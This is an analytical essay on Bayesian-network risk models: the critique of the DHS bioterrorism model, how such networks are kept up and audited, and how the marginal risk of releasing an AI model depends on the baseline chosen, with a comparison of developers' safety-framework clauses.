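Unlike a faulty valve, terrorists can study the defences against them and change their plans. When the National Research Council reviewed a model from the US Department of Homeland Security in 2008, its central complaint was that the model did not account for this. The department had used an event tree to rank 28 biological agents by risk, with experts supplying the probability of each choice a terrorist might make. The reviewers argued that the analysis should instead calculate an adversary's choices from the adversary's aims and the defences in place.

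The example network can show why. Suppose that, if C is true, attackers go for the power grid with a probability of 70% and for hospitals with a probability of 30%. An attack on either has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a new defence cuts this to 2% for the grid. With fixed choices, the chance of a disaster falls from 10% to

0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 4.4%.

If the attackers notice the defence and all switch to hospitals, the chance stays at 10% despite the spending. To represent this, the modeller can draw an arrow from the defence to the choice of target, or replace that choice with a decision node that selects the attacker's best option. SaferAI's cyber networks keep defences fixed, so anyone who used them to judge a new defence would have the same problem.

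Some of the reviewers, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to make the point in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*. They argued that such a model would have multiplied a small probability for the target by a small probability for the weapon, giving a result low enough to dismiss the threat. This is less convincing than the argument about adaptation. Any one plot can have a low probability even when there is a high probability that some plot succeeds, and we can identify the successful plot only in hindsight.

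The review also criticised the epidemic model as too detailed, because it required data that did not exist for any of the agents. Because the department published only relative risks, readers could not see how large the probabilities or losses were. The committee advised against using the model for decisions until the department had corrected the model's faults.

The Department of Homeland Security disputed much of this in its *DHS S&T Technical Review of NRC Draft Report* (2008). It replied that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims when they gave their probabilities. It also objected that the proposed alternatives assumed attackers always knew which choice would do the most damage, which even the government's own models could not reliably predict. It admitted to one mathematical mistake, which it said had not affected the results.

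Both sides were partly right. In the example, if half of the attackers who would have chosen the grid notice the defence and switch, the chance of a disaster is 7.2%, compared with 4.4% if none do and 10% if all do. But an analyst's estimate can allow for adaptation only to defences the analyst had in mind, so it needs revising whenever someone considers a new one. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, added that attackers often know things analysts don't, and that questioning the analysts more carefully can't fix this.

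Red teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win, is one way to find out how attackers might adapt. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* recommended it as a fairly cheap validation test. The exercise would show whether players switch targets when they see a new defence, but players may not act as terrorists would, and it can't measure how often real attacks will occur.

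The department also pointed out that a simpler analysis, run alongside the main model, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the model's priorities. The same department ran both as parts of one assessment, so shared assumptions could explain the agreement.

The model stayed in use. The department said that several of the recommendations were already in its 2008 version and that it would start exploring other methods in 2009. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, later reported that government laboratories had updated the data on eight agents since 2010. Better data on pathogens would not answer the main objection, which concerned terrorists' choices.

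### Upkeep and audit

A network that passes every test can still go out of date. The workshop's participants proposed recording the assumption behind each number, the evidence for it, and the modeller's confidence. Part of such a record for the example network might look like this.

| Part of the network | Assumption | Reason to revise it |
|---|---|---|
| P(C) = 20% | Progress continues at about its recent pace | A much more capable model appears |
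| P(A given C) = 10% | Companies install security fixes as slowly as they do now | New data show that AI has made them much faster |
| No arrow between A and B | Cyberattacks do not disable the systems that control AI | An attack does exactly that |

The last row is easy to forget because a missing arrow has no number attached. Jackson and colleagues' cyber paper cites earlier work on the need to review a network's structure regularly, as well as its probabilities.

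Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update. Most wanted revisions to follow significant events, such as a more capable model, a new kind of attack or a new evaluation, and not just the calendar. Relying on such triggers can bias the estimates, because alarming news attracts more attention than reassuring news. If the modeller of the example network raises the probability of C to 43% after a high benchmark result but leaves it at 20% after a low one, the estimate will average 30% after one benchmark, when it should average 20%. A scheduled review would also take the low results into account.

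The modeller should not be the only one to validate the network. In one arrangement that Touzet and colleagues describe, AI developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Developers know their systems best, but they have the most to gain from a low risk estimate. Participants in the workshop agreed that no organisation should both help a developer with its model and later audit that model. The workshop paper suggests assigning auditors at random so that developers cannot choose lenient ones.

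Auditors need to see the probability tables as well as the diagram, but some of this information could help an attacker. The participants therefore favoured publishing general findings and giving detailed scenarios and numbers only to trusted bodies. They also discussed legal protection for organisations that disclose a danger before anyone has a remedy, because without it a company may be safer keeping quiet.

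Parnell and colleagues wanted an independent panel to guide the bioterrorism team through its corrections, review the results and report on progress to the government. Finding people for a similar panel on AI could be difficult. The workshop paper compares SaferAI's scenarios with Berkeley's risk thresholds, and builders of both approaches helped write it. An audit by either group would bring useful expertise, but it would not be fully independent. Statisticians and safety engineers from other industries could check much of a network without being AI specialists, including whether its probabilities are conditional on the right events, whether its ranges are too narrow, and whether its builders have answered their critics.

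## Using a network as the baseline for marginal risk

A developer that is about to release a model can't decide whether the world has AI. It can only decide whether to add one more model, so it needs to know the marginal risk, which is the risk that this decision adds to the baseline. A network gives the marginal risk as the difference between two runs:

marginal risk = P(H | do(release)) − P(H | do(no release)).

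The "do" means someone sets the variable instead of observing it. Both runs cover the same period and use the same tables, except those the release changes.

Suppose that in the example network a release raises the probability of the capability (C) from 20% to 30% and has no other effect. The probability of at least one disaster (H) rises from 3.8% to 5.1%, so the release adds 1.3 percentage points. If other developers have already raised the probability of C to 50%, and the release takes it to 55%, P(H) rises from 7.8% to 8.5%, so the release adds only 0.7 points. The marginal risk is about half as large in the second case, although the total risk after the release is much higher.

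Analysts also need to define the run without the release. If a rival would offer a similar model three months later, that run should include the rival's model for most of the period. The release then adds little risk because it only makes the capability available sooner. Marginal risk can even be negative. If the first release also helped defenders enough to cut P(A | C), the chance of a cyber disaster given the capability, from 10% to 5%, P(H) would be 3.7% with the release and 3.8% without it.

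### Why observed releases mislead

Comparing periods when developers released models with periods when they held them back would not give the marginal risk, because developers may release when they already think the world is safe. Suppose a developer's private research suggests half the time that the capability is distant and half the time that it is close. Without a release, C has a probability of 5% in the first case and 35% in the second, and a release adds ten percentage points in either case.

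| Research suggests that the capability is | P(H) without release | P(H) with release | Chance that the developer releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant | 1.8% | 3.1% | 90% |
| Close | 5.8% | 7.1% | 10% |

Nine releases in ten happen when the capability looks distant, so an observer who sees a release should put P(H) at 0.9 × 3.1% + 0.1 × 7.1% = 3.5%. An observer who sees the developer hold back should put it at 5.4%. Both figures are good forecasts, but comparing them suggests that release lowers the risk by 1.9 points, although it raises the risk by 1.3 points in both rows.

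To calculate the effect of the decision, the modeller removes the arrow from the research to the release and leaves everything else unchanged. The two rows then count equally, which gives 5.1% with the release and 3.8% without it. Pearl's do-calculus, which Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper describes as a framework for predicting the effects of deliberate interventions, extends this method to more complicated diagrams. The correction requires a node for whatever influenced the developer, so an outsider who doesn't know about the research can't make it from a record of releases and disasters, however long.

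### One release, four baselines

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline assumes a world with no modern AI systems, or with only the technology of a given year, such as 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers do not consistently specify which one they use. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), add the developer's own previous model as another option.

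The table applies four baselines to the second release above. Without any AI, loss of control is impossible, and we assume a 0.8% chance of a cyber disaster. With the tools of an earlier year, C is false. For the last row, we leave rivals out of both runs and assume the new model raises P(C) from 30% to 40%.

| Comparison world | P(H) in that world | P(H) with the release | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
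| No AI | 0.8% | 8.5% | 7.7 points |
| Tools of an earlier year | 1.1% | 8.5% | 7.4 points |
| Models now available | 7.8% | 8.5% | 0.7 points |
| The developer's own earlier model, without rivals | 5.1% | 6.5% | 1.3 points |

The largest answer is more than ten times the smallest. The first two rows measure what all the releases so far have added, which is the figure a government might want. They don't measure what this developer's decision adds, since most of the 7.7 points came from earlier releases.

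SaferAI's cyber networks use a baseline in which attackers get no real help from AI. One of the biological and chemical tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026), the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. ChatGPT appeared between 2021 and 2023, so the two years aren't interchangeable as baselines.

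Other companies compare a model with what is available now. According to Williams and colleagues, Microsoft's 2025 framework counts the capability a model adds to current tools, including open-weight models. Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. Amazon considers whether a model provides help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include rival AI models. This leaves the baseline undefined, adding to the problem of vague wording that Jackson and colleagues criticised in their cyber paper.

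Williams and colleagues read the sixth commitment of the EU's Code of Practice as allowing developers to compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to secure them. This makes sense, because thieves gain little by stealing a model no better than one they can download. They are less sure whether the Code also allows developers to compare their models with rivals' when assessing safety risks.

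### The debate on open weights

Much of this vocabulary comes from the debate over whether developers should publish their models' weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk. It found existing research insufficient to establish that risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. Earlier studies had reached different conclusions partly because they examined different parts of the problem and made different assumptions.

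Their framework has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. Each has a counterpart in a Bayesian network.

| Step | In a network |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Choose the nodes and arrows |
| Analyse the existing risk without open models | Run the network without the release |
| Analyse the existing defences | Add defence nodes and their tables |
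| Present evidence of the marginal risk | Justify the entries that the release changes |
| Analyse how hard the new risk is to defend against | Run the release again with new defences |
| State the uncertainty and assumptions | Vary the inputs and record what the diagram omits |

Participants in the debate have used two baselines, closed models and pre-existing technologies such as internet search. Suppose P(C) is 20% without the release, 25% if the developer offers the model through a monitored service, and 30% if it publishes the weights. Publishing adds 1.3 points compared with no release but 0.7 points compared with the monitored service. The first figure is relevant to whether the model should be available at all, and the second to how. The second figure could grow over a longer period, because a developer can improve the safeguards on its own service but can't recall published weights.

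### Lowering safeguards after a rival's release

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. In some cases, this allows a developer to weaken its safeguards because a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones.

The clearest marginal-risk clause is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. In August 2026, OpenAI announced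 that it was rewriting the framework, as reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, it still used the framework to rate its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 had a similar clause, which Williams and colleagues quote. If another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The 2026 policy replaces this clause with a broader change: Anthropic no longer commits to bringing the absolute risk of its models down to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. The policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic says it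 made its earlier commitment without regard to other developers, but the May 2025 clause was already an exception.

The current policy also has two commitments that can make its safeguards stricter. If Anthropic is clearly the first to build a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate its own AI research, it will delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall risk reduction. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, although Anthropic says it might still pause.

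Safeguards cost money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which samples every token (a word or part of a word) the model processes, uses roughly 20% more computing power. A developer that spends this much while its rivals don't has an incentive to judge their safeguards weak, though Williams and colleagues note that no company gives competition as a reason for its marginal risk clause.

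To use such a clause properly, a developer has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would hardly change the total risk. Capability is difficult to establish even for the developer's own models. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model needed them. Comparing safeguards depends on knowing about measures that rivals may keep secret.

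The example network shows how much a developer could underestimate the risk of relaxing its own safeguards if it misjudges a rival's. Suppose the developer believes that a rival's model has raised P(C) to 50%, so that relaxing its own safeguards would raise P(C) only to 55% and add 0.7 points. If the rival's safeguards actually work, P(C) is still 20%, and relaxing raises it to 50%, which adds 4 points. A 20% chance of being wrong about the rival doubles the expected addition to 1.3 points.

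Even a correct assessment of the rival doesn't settle the third question. Williams and colleagues say total misuse would stay the same if criminals know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Accidents such as bad medical advice increase with the number of users, so a second careless company harms people the first never reached.

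The risk of loss of control may come closest to adding up across models. If each of two unsafe models independently has a 1% chance of causing it, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. The example network doesn't capture this because C is true as soon as one widely available AI has the capability, so a second such AI changes nothing. We can correct this by making the loss-of-control disaster (B) depend on the number of systems. If each system independently has a 5% chance of causing B, two systems give a 9.75% chance, and P(H) rises from 14.5% to 18.8%. The second release therefore adds 4.3 percentage points, compared with zero in the original network. When a network shows that a release adds almost no risk, a reviewer should check whether its structure made that result inevitable.

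### Is marginal risk the right standard?

The main argument for marginal risk is that it describes what a decision changes. If the total risk is 8.5% and withholding a model would reduce it only to 7.8%, the developer can't claim credit for preventing more than 0.7 percentage points. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

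Other industries also use relative standards. One principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. But Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, and total risk where AI creates a new one. For loss of control, marginal and total risk are the same if the baseline has no AI. The paper also recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. In the example network, the first release increases the risk by 35% of its previous value and the second by 9%. This relative increase shrinks faster than the increase in percentage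 points because the baseline has also grown.

Critics object that the standard makes a rising danger look normal. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds less than one percentage point to P(H), and sixteen releases in a row each raise P(C) by five points. Each adds about 0.7 points to P(H), so all sixteen pass. By the end, the capability is certain and P(H) has risen from 3.8% to 14.5%. If the regulator had measured every release from the original 3.8%, the second would have exceeded the limit. Alaga and Chen warn of this accumulation, and Ziosi and colleagues cite their warning that shifting baselines could create a "boiling frog" dynamic. A fixed baseline can be unfair to latecomers, though, since reckless developers may have used up the whole allowance before a careful one arrives.

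The blog post *Marginal risk is BS* calls the concept an excuse for building dangerous systems and draws an analogy to a biological laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The analogy is weaker than it seems, because a correct marginal calculation would not excuse the laboratory. If ten other laboratories are equally careless and accidents are independent, the eleventh still adds 0.9 percentage points, bringing the total monthly risk to 10.5%. The excuse works when one dangerous model makes the next redundant, as C does in the example network.

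A developer could compromise by reporting both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic has committed to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if their marginal contribution is limited. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and cites marginal risk as part of its reason for going ahead, it must also describe its competitors' safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

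This would have exposed the drift in the sixteen releases, but it would not have stopped any of them. If each developer answers only for the risk it adds, nobody is responsible for the total. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, writing in a personal capacity, defended Anthropic on the grounds that it could always revise its policy if others did not adopt similar commitments. That is a fair defence against the charge of breaking a promise, but it also means that someone other than the developers has to enforce a limit on the total.

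The total is also the less certain figure, so a developer can dismiss it more easily. A third figure would help, which is the risk that all releases have added since a fixed date. In the second example, P(H) has risen 4.7 points from 3.8%. Like the marginal risk, this figure is a difference between two runs, but it also shows the drift.

### Dividing the risk among developers

Developers' separate contributions to the risk may not sum to the total, so a regulator can't rely on them to divide it. Suppose two developers would each have an independent 50% chance of making the capability widely available by releasing a model, and nobody else can. P(H) is 1.1% if neither releases a model, 7.8% if one does, and 11.1% if both do. Either release alone adds 6.7 points, but both together add 10 points rather than the 13.4 you would get by summing them.

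| Method | Each developer | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Add each developer to a world with the other's model | 3.4 points | 6.7 points |
| Add each developer to a world without the other's model | 6.7 points | 13.4 points |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 5 points | 10 points |

The gap can be far larger. An example in the comments on *Marginal risk is BS* has three developers with a total risk of 89.28%, of which the third adds only 2.88 points. The numbers fit a case where each developer independently has an 80% chance of building a dangerous AI, and catastrophe is 90% likely if any of them does. The three marginal risks sum to less than nine points, so about 80 points of the total are not counted in any developer's marginal risk.

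The opposite can happen if two models are dangerous only in combination, for instance because one plans an attack well and the other writes the code. Removing either model would then remove all of the added risk, so each developer's marginal contribution equals the full added risk, and the two contributions sum to twice that amount.

Shapley values always add up to the total, so they are suitable for dividing liability or the cost of defences, but not for predicting the effect of a decision. In the table, persuading one developer to withdraw would reduce the risk by 3.4 points, not five.

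The same problem arises in liability law. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause cancer. Each company can truthfully argue that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure at its mine, and by Meta's test none of the mines would be uniquely responsible. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every company liable.

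A developer's expectations about its rivals can also make a limit ineffective. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers include the risk they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose neither developer in the two-developer example is allowed to add more than five points. A developer that expects the other to hold back would count its own release as adding 6.7 points, which exceeds the limit. If it expects the other to release, it would count only 3.4 points, and the limit would allow the release. If each expects the other to release, both can do so within the limit, and together they add 10 points.

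### Losing the world without AI

A pre-AI baseline stays fixed, but it gets harder to estimate over time. In a trial that compares novices with and without AI, the group without it may do worse than people did in 2021 because they have used AI for years. This would make AI's help look larger. Their search results may also contain text and software written by AI, which would make its help look smaller.

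Removing AI from today's world is also different from imagining a world that never had it. Suppose companies now rely on AI to find and fix security flaws. If it vanished, a cyber disaster might have a 3% chance until they had rebuilt the teams it replaced, compared with 0.8% in a world that had kept those teams. AI as a whole would then appear to add 5.5 percentage points of risk relative to the first world and 7.7 relative to the second. Both answers are valid, but a modeller who sets a node to "no AI" has to change the defence tables to match the world being modelled.

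Modellers can reduce the problem by recording the baseline while people still remember it. Expert estimates marked with their dates, old incident data and measurements of how well people work without AI would help. These records will not show what would have changed even without AI, such as the number of criminals or the quality of ordinary software.

### Which errors cancel

Supporters of marginal risk often argue that it is easier to estimate than the total. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, take this approach to replacing an existing process with AI, where the correct outcomes needed to measure either system's risk may be unavailable. In a network, an error that affects both runs equally disappears when we subtract one from the other. If a release acts only through C,

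marginal risk = [P(H | C) − P(H | not C)] × increase in P(C).

The example gives 0.134 × 0.10, or 1.3 percentage points. The formula doesn't include the starting value of P(C), which had a large effect on the total in the sensitivity analysis. The table shows what happens if the first release is evaluated with the original numbers but the true values are different.

| What is actually true | P(H) without release | P(H) with release | Added |
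|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 3.8% | 5.1% | 1.3 points |
| An unrelated disaster has a 2% chance | 5.7% | 7.0% | 1.3 points |
| P(C) is ten points higher in both runs | 5.1% | 6.5% | 1.3 points |
| P(A given not C) is 3%, not 1% | 5.4% | 6.5% | 1.1 points |
| P(A given C) is 20%, not 10% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 2.3 points |
| The release raises P(C) by 20 points, not 10 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 2.7 points |

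The first two errors cancel almost completely, and the third mostly cancels. The last two don't, because they concern the links through which the release acts. Doubling the effect of the release on P(C) doubles the marginal risk. The estimate of that effect also has the least direct evidence behind it, since the developer has to make it before anyone outside has used the model.

Rankings are more robust if the options work through the same link. Publishing the weights in the earlier example adds twice as much risk as offering a monitored service, whatever the chance of a disaster given C, because it raises P(C) by twice as much. The ranking can change if the options use different links. Suppose one release raises P(C) from 20% to 25%, while another leaves P(C) at 20% but gives attackers a tool that raises P(A | C) from 10% to 14%. The first adds 0.7 percentage points and the second adds 0.8.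 If P(C) actually starts at 10%, and the first release still raises it by five points, the second adds only 0.4 and is the safer choice.

Errors cancel only if the analyst uses the same values for the uncertain inputs in both runs. Suppose P(C) without the release is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, and the release adds ten points either way. If both runs use the same starting value, the release always adds 1.3 points to the estimated risk. If the values are drawn separately, the estimated change can range from a reduction of 1.3 points to an increase of 4, with a one-in-four chance that the release appears to reduce risk.
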